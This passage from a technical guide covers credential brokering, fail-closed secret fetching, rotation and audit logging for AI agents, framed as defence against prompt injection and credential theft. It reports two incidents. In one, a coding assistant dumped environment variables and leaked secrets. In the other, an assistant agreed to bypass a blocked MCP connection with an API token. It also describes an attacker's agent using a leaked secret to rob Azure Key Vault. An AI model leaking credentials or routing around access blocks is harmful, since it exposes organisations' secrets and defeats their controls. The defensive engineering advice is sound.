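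The signed token in step 2 is a bearer token, and HashiCorp warns against sharing it with other applications. Kubernetes places it in the pod's containers by default, and in a sidecar design those include the agent's container. The agent could then use it to log in to Vault and read the secrets that the sidecar is supposed to hide. An administrator can prevent this by making the token available only to the sidecar.

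### A policy of three lines

HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets for database credential management* gives this policy for a program that reads from a database:

```
path "database/creds/readonly" {
  capabilities = [ "read" ]
}
```

The path identifies an entry in Vault, and the capabilities are the operations the policy permits there. According to HashiCorp's *Policies*, Vault denies by default, so a sidecar with only this policy cannot fetch a backup key or change the database settings. An administrator can confirm this before the agent starts work by using a command shown in HashiCorp's *Access controls with Vault policies*. The command lists what a token can do at a given path and returns `deny` if the policy leaves that path out.

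If a Vault token has two policies for the same path, it gets the capabilities of both. If somebody attaches a second policy to a role for one urgent job, the role therefore keeps any extra access until somebody removes that policy. HashiCorp's *Introduction to policies* recommends one policy per team because teams that share a policy could read each other's secrets, and the same reasoning applies to agents.

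HashiCorp has announced a stricter rule for agents that act on a person's behalf. The agent can take an action only if the person's policies, the agent's policies, a separate permission ceiling and the permissions in that request's token all allow it. For example, if an engineer may read and delete backups and an agent may read and write them, an agent working for that engineer can only read them. Only selected customers had access to the feature when HashiCorp announced it.

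### Four roles and 12 secrets

Consider an invented company with four agents and 12 secrets:

| Role | Secrets it needs |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Metrics key, log-search token, alerting key |
| Deployment | GitHub token, container registry token, cloud deployment key |
| Database migration | Passwords for the orders, customers and billing databases |
| Backup | Database backup password, storage key, encryption key |

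If the four agents share one account in the secret store, every role can use all 12 secrets, which makes 4 × 12 = 48 role-secret pairs. Giving each role its own policy, limited to three secrets, reduces this to 4 × 3 = 12 pairs. An attacker who takes control of the monitoring agent through prompt injection can then reach three secrets instead of all 12. Separate policies also help trace leaks. If the storage key turns up in public, the company knows that only the backup role could have fetched it.

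The smaller number is correct only if no two roles need the same secret. The migration and backup agents both work with the orders database, so the company has to create two database accounts, one with permission to read tables for the backup agent and one with permission to change them for the migration agent. If the agents shared an account, the backup agent could alter the orders table no matter how carefully the company wrote its Vault policies.

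### Why counting secrets is not enough

Suppose the storage key lets the backup agent read, write and delete files. The agent needs to write new backups and perhaps read them back to check them, but it doesn't need to delete old ones because the storage service can do that on a schedule. If the company replaces the key with one that doesn't allow deletion, the count is still 12 pairs, but a prompt injection can no longer make the agent delete backups. The company also has to prevent overwriting, which can destroy backups too.

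The number of agent-secret pairs can fall while the risk grows. If the company replaced all 12 secrets with one administrator token and gave it to all four agents, there would be only four pairs, but every agent could perform every operation. A useful review therefore lists the operations each role can perform on each system, as well as the secrets it can fetch.

Vault's terms can mislead a reviewer. The `read` in the three-line policy refers to the type of web request, and HashiCorp notes that reading a path like this one creates a new database login. Database commands that an administrator has stored under the name `readonly` determine what the login can do. In HashiCorp's tutorial, these commands grant permission only to read tables. If someone changed them to allow deletion as well, the policy would look the same.

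An agent may also be able to indirectly use credentials it was not given, as in the earlier build-script example. If the deployment agent can install code on the backup server, that code can use the server's credentials.

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), an IETF draft that separates approval from credential handling, adds that an attacker who controls several agents can combine their permissions. In the example, if the migration agent empties the orders database, the company can restore it from backups unless the attacker also controls a backup agent that can delete them. Separate roles force the attacker to compromise both agents, but one hostile bug report might do that if both agents read it. Hartman recommends monitoring activity across agents for patterns that would look harmless in any one of them.

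### Credentials that expire

The login that Vault creates is a dynamic credential, which does not exist until a program requests it. Vault connects to the database with an administrator's account, creates a user with a random password, and returns the username and password. In the tutorial, the login lasts an hour by default and 24 hours at most.

Every request produces a different username, which separates one agent's session from another's in the database's own logs. The drawbacks, according to Lynch and Panchal in *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, are that the system depends on Vault's availability and makes more connections to the database. Vault also has to hold an account that can create users, which is more powerful than any login it issues to an agent.

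Expiry works well against the password copies that agents accidentally leave behind. A password in a session history or an old git commit is useless the next day, even if nobody has noticed the leak. Expiry does much less against an attacker who is active while the password works, because deleting a table can take seconds. An attacker who controls an agent can also request a new login when the old one expires, since the agent's workload identity has not changed.

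Short-lived credentials also suit tools that sign their requests, for which placeholders do not work. A broker can request temporary keys for a particular role from the AWS Security Token Service and attach a session policy that limits their permissions further. The command-line tool then signs requests with these keys as usual. Hartman lists similar mechanisms at other providers, including Google Cloud access tokens and GitHub tokens limited to chosen repositories.

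The minimum lifetime of a credential depends on the service. Hartman gives an example of requesting a token that lasts 60 seconds, but AWS issues temporary role keys for at least 15 minutes, and GitHub's tokens of this kind last an hour unless somebody revokes them sooner.

### The dispute over proxies and short-lived tokens

A broker can either keep every credential away from the agent or give it one that soon expires. Hartman's draft recommends short-lived tokens wherever a service can issue them, with a proxy as the fallback. The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, and its March 2026 version was set to expire on 30 September.

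The advantages of tokens over a proxy are mostly practical. A proxy relays every request, which adds delay, and it has to support each service's format. If it fails, all the agents that depend on it stop. With a broker that issues tokens, an agent contacts the broker only when it needs a new token, then calls the service directly with its usual software.

Hartman accepts that the agent then holds a real credential in memory. An attacker who copies it can use it from another machine until it expires, out of sight of the broker. The draft's remedy is to bind each token to a cryptographic key with a standard called DPoP:

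1. The agent generates a pair of keys and gives the public one to the broker.
2. The broker issues a token that is tied to this public key.
3. The agent signs each request with its private key.
4. The service checks both the token and the signature.

A stolen token fails at step 4 unless the attacker also has the private key. But the private key is also in the agent's environment, so a prompt injection that can make the agent print the token may be able to make it print the key too. Hartman lists the theft of both as a remaining risk.

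Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, calls the draft's preference "backward" for most enterprises today. DPoP requires the service to check a signature, and Posta says that services don't do this for GitHub's personal tokens, API keys or the great majority of OAuth tokens for business software. For those services, the agent would hold an ordinary bearer token, though it might expire quickly. Posta therefore wants the proxy to come first. The post promotes a commercial gateway that works this way and gives no survey to support its claim about OAuth tokens, but its objection to DPoP is sound.

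The draft supports this view more than its recommendation suggests. Its security section requires brokers to use key-bound tokens to prevent replay, and the draft sends requests through a proxy when a service cannot check those tokens. If Posta is right that few services can check them, a company that followed these rules strictly would build mostly proxies. However, the draft also defines a basic tier without DPoP and describes it as a complete system. A company could stop at that tier and give its agents plain bearer tokens.

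Posta acknowledges that the gateway is a valuable target, because its database contains every user's GitHub and Slack tokens. Hartman describes a March 2026 attack that put credential-stealing code into packages of LiteLLM, a gateway that holds keys for many model providers. This risk is a strong reason to protect the broker, but it does little to justify preferring short-lived tokens, because a broker usually needs a long-lived credential to issue them.

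Sweeney proposed a compromise in another individual IETF draft in July 2026. The agent would hold a token limited to specific operations and resources but would not see the underlying OAuth token.

An infrastructure team can use different methods for different services, such as a proxy for GitHub and temporary keys for AWS's command-line tool.

For databases, Lynch and Panchal combine the two ideas. The agent calls a tool server, which obtains a short-lived login from Vault, runs the query and returns the results. The agent never receives the database password, and any copy that leaks from the tool server soon expires.

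Their design still gives the agent's program a token worth stealing. The program passes this token, which represents both the user and the agent, to the tool server, which presents it to Vault. If the agent can run its own commands, read the token and reach Vault over the network, it could log in itself and request the database password. The company should therefore use a firewall that lets the tool server contact Vault but blocks the agent.

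## A missing settings file: stopping when a secret cannot be fetched

Narrow roles and short-lived logins control which secrets an agent may use, but a secret also has to be available when the agent needs it. The security company NordLayer described an AI coding assistant that could not find a settings file and printed all the computer's environment variables instead.

According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, a quality assurance engineer had asked the assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to a GitLab access token in an environment configuration file. The file also held production passwords, a token for the company's human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an external AI service.

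The assistant also worked in a fresh copy of the project that did not contain the file. It then printed the environment variables, which exposed more passwords and tokens. Afterwards it wrote, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output", and recommended rotating them.

The discovery came from AI Scout, one of the security products NordLayer sells. The published account does not name the company involved, so outsiders cannot check it. Each step is believable, since coding agents normally read whole settings files, but one incident does not show how common the problem is.

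The ten readings happened while everything was working, and a broker that accepted a secret reference would have prevented them. The missing file is a separate problem, and probably a common one, because developers usually exclude such files from git, so a fresh copy of a project tends to lack them. The assistant only needed to know whether the token was set somewhere else, which the shell command `test -n "$GITLAB_TOKEN"` checks without printing anything. If it wasn't, the assistant should have failed closed by stopping and asking the engineer for access.

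Telling agents to stop is a weak remedy. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer told TechRadar that agents don't retain rules between sessions and sometimes break specific instructions. In this case, the project's own instructions sent the assistant to the file. It is safer to have a broker refuse the request and to leave no other credentials in the agent's environment, because a refusal works only if the agent has no other way to get access. In NordLayer's second incident, an assistant's MCP connection appeared to block a company's Confluence pages, but when an employee suggested using an API token, the assistant confirmed that it would get around the block.

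### Five outcomes of a fetch

A broker that requests a secret from a store can get five different results, and they call for different responses:

| Outcome | What the broker should do | What the agent should be told | Retry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value returned | Use it for the approved request | The service's response, without the secret | Not needed |
| Secret absent | Refuse and alert the reference's owner | This role cannot use the secret; stop and report it | No |
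| Access denied | Refuse and alert an administrator | The same message as for an absent secret | No |
| Store unreachable | Try a few more times, then refuse | The store is down; pause the job | Yes, with longer waits |
| Value empty or malformed | Discard it and alert the secret's owner | The stored secret is unusable; stop and report it | Not until somebody corrects it |

Automatic retries are justified only when the store is unreachable. In the other failures, the store has responded, and a retry a second later will normally get the same response.

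The agent gets the same message for an absent secret and a denied one because it can't fix either problem. Separate messages would also let an attacker use prompt injection to find out which names exist in the store. The administrator needs to know the difference, since an absent secret often means a spelling mistake, while repeated denials may indicate an attack. The broker should therefore record the exact outcome without revealing it to the agent.

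A message that only reports a failure may prompt the agent to try something else. A better message includes the reference, an instruction to stop the job, and the name of the person who can help. The agent may still ignore it, so the message can only supplement the refusal.

### Code with one way forward

The following pseudocode handles all five outcomes. It assumes that the broker has already approved the request itself:

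```
use_secret(ref, role, request):
    for delay in [0, 1, 4]:                  # seconds
        wait(delay)
        result = store.fetch(ref, identity = role)
        if result.status != UNREACHABLE:
            break

    if result.status == OK and not well_formed(ref, result.value):
        result.status = MALFORMED

    record(ref, role, result.status)         # never the value
    if result.status == OK:
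        return send(request, result.value)
    return refusal(ref, result.status)
```

The broker sends the request only if the status is `OK`, so an unfamiliar status leads to a refusal. This is safer than listing the known errors and continuing otherwise, because a store may return an error the programmer did not foresee. A stricter broker would also refuse if it could not write the record.

The function `well_formed` checks the value against what the administrator expects for that reference. At a minimum, the value must not be empty. The function can also check the length, a known prefix, or a stray line break at the end, which people often add when they paste a key. It can't confirm that the service will accept the credential. For example, Corvic's FRED connector failed because the vault sent the key in the wrong part of the request, so the key could have passed all of these checks.

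Programmers often add three fallbacks to code like this, and all of them are dangerous here:

- **A default value.** A program with a built-in test password may connect to a test database and report that the production job succeeded.
- **An older key.** Secrets Manager keeps the preceding version of a secret under the label `AWSPREVIOUS`. If the owner rotated the secret because somebody stole it, a broker that falls back on this version keeps the stolen credential in use.
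- **A broader identity.** If a role cannot fetch a secret and the broker tries again with an administrator's account, the role's limits no longer mean anything.

For the GitLab token, the store would have reported that the secret was absent, and the broker would have recorded this and refused the request. The engineer would then have had to supply the token or fix the reference, which is a minor inconvenience compared with exposing the rest of the computer's credentials in the context window.

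### How `asm-exec` handles a missing value

AWS's `asm-exec` wrapper does not always stop when a value is missing. If a reference produces an empty string, AWS advises users to check whether the JSON key at the end of the reference exists in the entry. A misspelled key such as `pasword` may therefore produce a command with no password, which the wrapper may run anyway.

The effect depends on the program that receives the empty string. AWS's MySQL example puts the reference directly after the option `-p`. If the result is empty, only `-p` remains, and the MySQL client prompts for a password at the terminal. A job that runs at night may then hang because nobody is there to answer. PostgreSQL's client treats an empty password as a missing one and looks in the user's `.pgpass` file. If that file contains an old password for the same account, the client uses it, and a spelling mistake has caused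 the fallback that the pseudocode avoids.

A second difficulty is that the fallback can use different credentials. When the local service is not running, `asm-exec` fetches the secret from AWS's server, which is harmless if both routes use the same role. However, the local service uses the AWS credentials in its own environment, while `asm-exec` signs its request with the first credentials it finds. According to AWS, it checks the environment variables and then the AWS command-line tool. If an administrator has given the local service a narrow role and a developer's own keys are in the environment variables, a crash of the local service would cause `asm-exec` to fetch the secret with the developer's broader permissions.

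A denial might have the same effect. According to the skill's instructions, the final error, "Failed to resolve", means that both routes were unreachable "or returned no value". This suggests that `asm-exec` may try the server after the local service responds without a value, although AWS doesn't say whether a denial counts. An administrator can avoid the question by giving both routes the same role, or by removing all other AWS credentials from the machine.

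The error messages don't match the five outcomes well either. For "Secret not found", AWS tells users to check both that the secret exists and that their role has permission to fetch it. "Failed to resolve" can mean a stopped service, expired credentials, the wrong region or a missing permission. An agent that gets either message cannot tell whether to wait or stop, so teams that use the skill should tell their agents to stop.

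### Solace checks before deployment

Configuration files for Agent Mesh, Solace's platform for running groups of agents, can contain variables such as `${ANTHROPIC_API_KEY}`. A command-line tool replaces these variables with their values before it sends the configuration to the platform. Solace's *Secrets and Variables* explains that the tool reports an error if a variable has no value and no default. The developer learns about a missing key before the tool changes anything.

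The same syntax accepts a default after a comma. Solace's example uses one for the web address of Anthropic's API, which is harmless because the address is public. The description doesn't restrict defaults to public values, so a developer could also write one for a key. Solace warns developers never to use "a plausible-looking fake" in place of a secret, but a reviewer would have to enforce that rule.

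The tool also searches several places for a value, including the `.env` file in the nearest parent folder. If a developer starts in a fresh copy of a project without a `.env` file, the tool may therefore get another project's key from a parent folder and report no error. The `--no-dotenv` option turns off this automatic search and is a sensible choice for production.

For secrets in HashiCorp's Vault, Solace treats an empty value as an error because "an empty credential is worse than a missing one": a request without a credential can succeed anonymously and return less data. Suppose an agent uses an empty token to list a company's code repositories on a service that shows public ones to anybody. The agent would get a short list and no error, and it might conclude that somebody had deleted the private repositories. This is a good argument for the `well_formed` check, since the service's response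 would not reveal the mistake.

Solace is less strict about skills, whose tools can look up their secrets when the agent loads the skill. If a reference fails at that point, the platform leaves out that tool and loads the others. It logs a warning but sends the user no message. This protects the secret, but the agent doesn't learn why the tool is missing, and an agent with a shell may look for another way to do the job, as the assistant in NordLayer's report did. Correcting the reference may not restore the tool, because the platform does not retry the lookup while any session is using the skill. Solace recommends restarting the agent.

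### Required and optional secrets in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, the container system from the healthcare example, treats the secrets a pod refers to as required by default. *Secrets*, from the Kubernetes 1.36 documentation, states that none of a pod's containers start until all its required secrets are available. If a secret exists but lacks the key the pod names, the pod fails during startup. This is stricter than `asm-exec`, which can turn the same mistake into an empty string.

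Kubernetes also keeps retrying when it can't fetch a secret, whether the secret does not exist or the connection has failed, and it records the reason in an event that an administrator can read. Retrying is reasonable here because the containers have not started, so waiting leaves no work half done. It would be a poor rule for an agent in the middle of a job, which could wait forever for a secret that nobody has created.

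A developer can turn this protection off with the line `optional: true`, and Kubernetes will then start the containers even if the secret is missing. This suits a key for an extra feature, such as sending usage statistics to an outside service. It is a bad way to get a pod running when the missing secret is the database password, because the program may use a default of its own instead.

Kubernetes does little to check a secret's contents beyond confirming that they are present. It requires a secret for encrypted connections to include both a certificate and a key, but does not validate either value. It checks that the credentials used to download containers are valid JSON, but not that they form a real Docker configuration. The program or broker that uses the secret has to check the value itself.

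### When stopping does harm

Failing closed protects secrets but reduces availability, and an outage of the secret store is likely to come at a bad time. Suppose a disk fills up at 3 a.m. and the orders database stops accepting new orders. An agent could fix this in a minute, but the store that holds the database password is down too. A broker that follows the pseudocode refuses the agent's request, and the company loses orders until a person steps in.

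The problem is worse if repairing the secret store depends on the store itself. If the password for the store's server is kept only in the store, nobody can log in to restart it when it fails. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, had a similar dependency, though it concerned engineers' access in general rather than a secret store. Its staff use the company's own security products to reach its infrastructure, so a network-wide outage could cut them off from the tools they needed to end it.

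These are good reasons to prepare for an outage, but weaker reasons to let the broker drop its checks during one. If it did, an attacker who can overload the store could choose when that happens. Companies have three better options, each of which covers part of the problem.

A broker can keep a fetched secret in memory for a fixed period and use it while the store is down. This differs from falling back on an older key because the administrator sets the period in advance and the broker refuses requests once that period ends.

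Such a cache covers only short outages. Let *T* be the cache's lifetime and *D* the length of the outage. If agents request the secret constantly, the cached copy's age when the outage starts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*. The copy lasts through the outage if its remaining life exceeds *D*, which happens with probability

*P* = 1 − *D*/*T*, for *D* < *T*.

With *T* = 300 seconds, the default for AWS's local service, the cache covers a one-minute outage 80% of the time and a four-minute outage 20% of the time. It never covers an outage of five minutes or more.

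The cache is even less help in rare emergencies. Administrators can list secrets for the local AWS service to load when it starts, but the service refreshes a secret only when a program requests it after the 300 seconds have passed. If no program had requested an emergency repair password for weeks, the cached copy would have expired long before the outage.

A longer cache lifetime would cover more outages, but it would also take longer to remove access. The store checks permissions when the local service fetches a secret, but not when a program later reads the cached copy. If an administrator withdraws a role's permission at noon and the cache lasts a day, the role could keep using the secret until the next morning. An hour might be acceptable for a key that only allows reading performance data, but five minutes is easier to defend for a password that allows deleting a database.

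A broker can fetch every secret that a job needs before the job starts. If a secret is missing, denied or malformed, the job can then stop before it changes anything. A database migration that stops halfway may leave a table that neither the old software nor the new can use.

According to Docker's *Secrets*, if a required credential is missing when a person selects Run, Docker's graphical launcher opens the field for entering it. This works well when somebody is at the screen, but for an unattended agent, the same check needs to refuse the run and send an alert.

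An agent investigating an outage doesn't know in advance which credentials it will need, so the broker can check every secret that the agent's role allows. This gets slow if the role has hundreds of secrets. Loading secrets at startup, as AWS's local service does, can't replace the check because the service accepts requests before it has finished loading. A check at the start of a job also can't prevent an outage an hour later.

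Many companies give a few engineers emergency credentials that work without the usual systems. This is called break-glass access, after the glass over a fire alarm. Every use should set off an alert, and the company should rotate the credentials afterwards.

Emergency access fails if too few people have it or nobody has practised. Cloudflare found that only a handful of its staff could use its emergency routes, and that these reached few tools. The company created backup authorisation for 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026. Cloudflare says it had earlier set out to test how its systems fail and to remove circular dependencies. Giving more people emergency access also creates more credentials that someone could steal, so the alerts matter more as the group grows.

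Agents should not have this access. If an agent can switch to emergency credentials whenever a fetch fails, those credentials are a broader identity that the broker falls back on. In the 3 a.m. example, the agent can still diagnose the full disk from data it is allowed to read and prepare the repair command for the on-call engineer. The company loses some time, but a person decides whether the emergency justifies bypassing the store.

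### A rotation halfway through a job

A cached secret can also become invalid while the store is working normally. Suppose a migration agent copies a large MySQL table in 100 batches and opens a new connection for each one. A broker supplies the password and caches it for 300 seconds. During batch 41, Secrets Manager rotates the password:

| Time | Event | Password the database accepts | Password in the store | Password in the cache |
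|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00:00 | The broker fetches the password | Old | Old | Old |
| 02:02:10 | Rotation changes the database | New | Old | Old |
| 02:02:12 | Rotation updates the store | New | New | Old |
| 02:02:30 | The database rejects the login for batch 42 | New | New | Old |
| 02:02:31 | The broker fetches again and logs in | New | New | New |

Batch 41 finishes normally because rotation does not drop open database connections, as AWS's *Lambda function rotation strategies* explains. At batch 42, the broker presents the old password and the database rejects it.

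The last step follows a method that *Rotate database credentials without restarting containers*, by Joy, recommends for ordinary programs. When MySQL rejects a login with error 1045, Joy's code refreshes the cached secret and tries to connect once more. It passes any other error to its caller without retrying, because a new password wouldn't fix a problem such as a network failure. A broker that uses AWS's local service can refresh the secret by adding `refreshNow=true` to its request, which bypasses the cache and replaces the cached value.

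The broker can safely repeat batch 42 because the database refused the login before running any of it. Repeating a batch after a timeout is riskier, because the database may have finished the work even though its reply was lost, and the rows could be copied twice.

One refresh is not always enough. If batch 42 had started at 02:02:11, the database would already have required the new password while the store still returned the old one. A well-designed broker therefore compares the refreshed password with the one the database rejected. If they are the same, it waits a few seconds and fetches again. If the password still hasn't changed, or the database rejects the new one too, the broker stops and reports an authentication failure. Trying `AWSPREVIOUS` would not help here, and repeated failed logins can lock the account.

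An agent that uses `asm-exec` has a harder time because AWS's instructions for the wrapper do not mention `refreshNow`, and the skill's hook blocks the agent from contacting the local service directly. The simplest response is to wait five minutes for the cached copy to expire. The team should include the wait in the agent's instructions, or the agent may respond to the rejected login by searching for another password.

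AWS also offers a form of rotation that avoids most of these failures by using two database accounts. Each rotation changes the password of the account that is not in use and then makes that account the current one. The cached login for the other account keeps working until the next rotation, which may be weeks away, so batch 42 would succeed. The company has to store a more powerful credential to create the second account. AWS warns that an administrator who changes the permissions of one account must change the other as well. Otherwise, an agent's permissions would depend on which account was current.

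If somebody steals the current password, the overlap that keeps the job running also keeps that password valid after one rotation, which only moves the agents to the other account. The owner has to rotate twice to invalidate the stolen password, and should also close open database connections, since a thief who has already logged in may stay connected after both rotations.

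## A five-minute intrusion into Azure: what access logs record

Rotating a stolen credential helps only if the owner learns of the theft in time. In a case Microsoft disclosed on 5 November 2026, an attacker's AI agent began taking data from an organisation's secret store five minutes after it started searching for leaked credentials. Logs made it possible to reconstruct the intrusion afterwards, but a person reading them would have had almost no chance to stop it.

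### From a GitHub search to the secret store

The agent found a client secret that somebody had left in a public GitHub repository. A client secret is the password an application uses to sign in to Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. The application then acts as a service principal, a software identity with its own permissions, which in this case covered Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secret store.

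GitGuardian gives the most detailed timings in Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026):

| Time | Event | Where a record would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The agent starts searching public GitHub | GitHub, outside the victim's systems |
| Within five minutes | It signs in as the service principal | Entra's sign-in log |
| Not stated | A batch of Key Vault requests fails because of a wrong API version | Key Vault's audit log |
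| About 28 seconds after the failures | Requests with the correct version succeed | Key Vault's audit log |
| 5:00 | The agent begins taking data from Key Vault | Key Vault's audit log |

If the successful requests were the start of the theft, the failures came at about 4 minutes 32 seconds.

Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who searched GitHub with ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents run penetration tests. GitGuardian counts the five-minute case as part of that campaign, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed the case only to agentic software in general. The logs would look much the same with either, since any agent would have had to sign in and call Key Vault.

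The records show which identity acted, when, and which requests failed, but they are weaker evidence of who was making the decisions. According to Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026), Microsoft treats failed requests followed by corrected ones as a sign of an agent. A person would have to work quickly to read an error and fix the requests in 28 seconds, but an ordinary script could try several versions in turn. In a similar intrusion at an internet provider, Microsoft judged that the evidence pointed to AI assistance but did not establish complete autonomy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data*.

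### Why a review the next day would have been too late

The victim had less than five minutes to respond. The GitHub search left nothing in the victim's logs, so the first event the victim could have noticed was the sign-in. Microsoft may have been able to date the search because it owns GitHub.

A valid client secret also produces a valid sign-in. Guessing passwords, by contrast, produces many failed sign-ins, and Storm-0940 caused more than 151,000 of them in one ARTEX campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). An alert for failed sign-ins would have caught that campaign but missed the five-minute intrusion. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, reports that sign-ins to customers' environments with valid application credentials came from a single IP address, starting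 on 28 October. Each customer could see only the sign-ins to its own environment, so the wider pattern was hard for any one victim to detect.

By the next morning, the data would have been gone for hours. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* points out that even a team that acknowledges every alert within five minutes could begin its investigation after the theft. The logs also add delay. Microsoft's documentation says Key Vault records can take up to ten minutes to become available, and AWS says CloudTrail, its audit log, delivers records about five minutes after a call on average.

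Infobae and Eurasia Review warn against treating this single case as typical. Some intrusions leave more time to respond. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes another Azure case, in which one compromised service principal carried out more than 300 discovery operations over about 15.5 hours and a second attempted more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes. If the discovery came first, an alert within a few hours might have prevented much of the damage.

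A late review is still necessary because an intruder may have created another way in. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* describes an ARTEX case in which the attackers added a credential to an application and gave the application the Global Administrator role. Rotating the original secret would not remove the new credential. GitGuardian therefore advises owners to check for new keys, accounts and role assignments after a rotation.

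### What one record should contain

A broker could write a record like this invented one each time an agent uses a secret:

```
time:         2026-11-12T02:03:00Z
agent:        migration-2
role:         database-migration
task:         CHANGE-1182
responsible:  Priya Nair
secret:       prod/orders-db/password
destination:  orders-db.internal, read all of table "orders"
decision:     allowed
```

The agent and role identify the workload and its permissions. The task links the credential's use to requested work, and the responsible person can say whether that use makes sense. The destination shows whether the request was a routine query or an upload to an unknown server. Logs should also record refused requests, since an attack may begin with several.

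The broker has to get this information from sources the agent can't change. It can take the agent and role from the workload identity, and the task and person from the system that assigns the work. If the agent supplied its own task number, a prompt injection could make it supply a false but plausible one.

The record contains a reference to the secret but never its value, because companies often copy logs to several systems and keep them for years, and many more people can read the logs than can read the secret. Logging full web addresses and error messages can be just as dangerous as logging the value, since a service like FRED expects its key in the address. Even an ordinary hash of a password is risky, because anyone with the log could hash a list of common passwords and look for a match.

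### One fetch followed by 40 uses

A secret store can log only the requests it receives. Suppose a migration agent runs 40 queries through a broker, one every six seconds from 02:00:00. The broker fetches the database password for the first query and caches it for 300 seconds. The last query runs at 02:03:54, before the cache expires, so the store logs one request and the broker logs 40 queries.

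Now suppose the agent's task is to add a column, but a prompt injection makes it read the whole orders table in query 31, at 02:03:00. The store's log looks the same as it would after a normal run, but an investigator can see from the record shown above, in the broker's log, that the query did not fit the task.

Over eight hours, a broker with this cache fetches the password at most 8 × 3,600 / 300 = 96 times, whether the agent runs 1,000 queries or 100,000. The number of fetches is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent used a secret.

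The store's log is still needed because somebody may go around the broker. The database's own log covers a further case, in which the attacker already has a copy of the password:

| Event | Store's fetch log | Broker's use log | Database's login log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent runs 40 queries through the broker | One fetch by the broker | 40 uses | Logins from the broker |
| Somebody fetches the password directly and uses it | One fetch by another identity | Nothing | A login from another machine |
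| Somebody uses a copy found on GitHub | Nothing | Nothing | A login from another machine |

The Azure intrusion began like the case in the last row. The agent found the client secret on GitHub, so it used the secret without first fetching it from a store. Entra's sign-in log corresponds to the database's log in that row. Once the agent started reading secrets from Key Vault, Key Vault could record each fetch.

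A company can look for mismatches between the logs. An unexpected identity in the store's log, or a database login with no matching use at the broker, suggests that somebody has bypassed the broker. This works only if all the logs are on, but PostgreSQL does not log successful connections by default, and an Azure administrator has to turn on Key Vault's audit log.

### AWS CloudTrail

CloudTrail records calls to AWS services, including Secrets Manager. A shortened, invented record of a fetch looks like this:

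```
"eventTime": "2026-11-12T02:00:00Z",
"eventSource": "secretsmanager.amazonaws.com",
"eventName": "GetSecretValue",
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/db-broker/CHANGE-1182"
},
"sourceIPAddress": "10.0.4.17",
"requestParameters": { "secretId": "prod/orders-db/password" },
"responseElements": null
```

The last line is `null` because CloudTrail leaves out the response to this call, which keeps the password out of the log. If AWS refuses the request, the record also has an error code such as `AccessDenied`.

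The record includes the time, the identity, the secret reference and the decision. It doesn't include a destination, because AWS has no information about what the broker will do with the password. It also has no dedicated field for a task, but a program can choose a session name when it takes on an AWS role, and the broker in this example used the task number. An administrator can also require a source identity, which might name the responsible person. The program cannot change the source identity after the session starts, even if it takes on another role.

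CloudTrail's event history covers the last 90 days, but many of the exposed settings files Apiiro found had been in their repositories for longer. To keep records longer, a company has to set up a trail, which saves them to storage.

Companies often build alerts with EventBridge, an AWS service that reacts to events, but it leaves out read-only calls recorded by CloudTrail unless the administrator enables them. AWS classes `GetSecretValue` as read-only, so a rule that watches for secret fetches may never fire and is worth testing with a harmless fetch.

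### HashiCorp Vault's audit devices

Vault sends audit records to audit devices, which can be files, the system log or network connections. A device normally receives one entry for each request and another for the response. The entries include the path, the operation, the client's address and the policies attached to the client's token. If the client logged in through Kubernetes, they can also identify its service account, so an investigator can tell the monitoring agent from the backup agent.

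Vault masks sensitive text with HMAC, the keyed function that services also use to check signed requests. For a password *v*, the log contains HMAC(*a*, *v*), where *a* is a secret value belonging to the audit device. Without *a*, someone who steals the log cannot test a list of common passwords against it.

An owner can still use the masked values to trace a leak. If a database password turns up in a public repository, an administrator can send it to Vault's `sys/audit-hash` endpoint, which returns the masked form, and search the log for that text. A match in a logged response shows which client received the password and when. This is most useful for dynamic credentials, since Vault creates a different password for each request.

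According to HashiCorp, the masking applies to text but not to numbers or true-or-false values, so a PIN stored as a number would appear in plaintext. An administrator can also exempt particular fields or turn off all masking with the `log_raw` option. They might be tempted to use that option during a difficult investigation, but the audit log would then record secrets in plaintext.

### Refusing requests when the log is unavailable

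If an administrator has enabled at least one audit device, Vault completes a request only when at least one device can record it. If the only device writes to a disk that is full, Vault stops serving secrets, but a second working device would let it continue. A new self-hosted Vault server has no audit devices, so it serves secrets without an audit log until an administrator enables a device.

HashiCorp says the refusal prevents an attacker from blocking the log and then stealing secrets. AWS CloudTrail, by contrast, delivers its records after the call, so a fetch does not wait for its record.

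Because of this refusal, an attacker could also stop every program that depends on Vault by filling the log's disk. An agent caught in a retry loop could fill the disk by accident.

A second device makes such an outage much less likely. Suppose each device is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If their failures are independent, both are unavailable 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.0001% of the time, or about 2.6 seconds a month. One device should write to a separate machine, because if both wrote to files on the same disk, a full disk would stop both.

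With two independent devices, refusing is the better rule for any secret that can change production systems. The remaining outages should be rare, and break-glass access covers them. For a key that only reads performance data, a broker could reasonably continue and hold its records in memory for a minute, although a crash would lose them.

### When an agent borrows a developer's identity

Many coding agents use the credentials of the developer who started them, so the service's log records everything the agent does under the developer's name. An investigator can't tell from the log whether the developer typed a command, the agent chose it while doing its task, or a prompt injection caused it.

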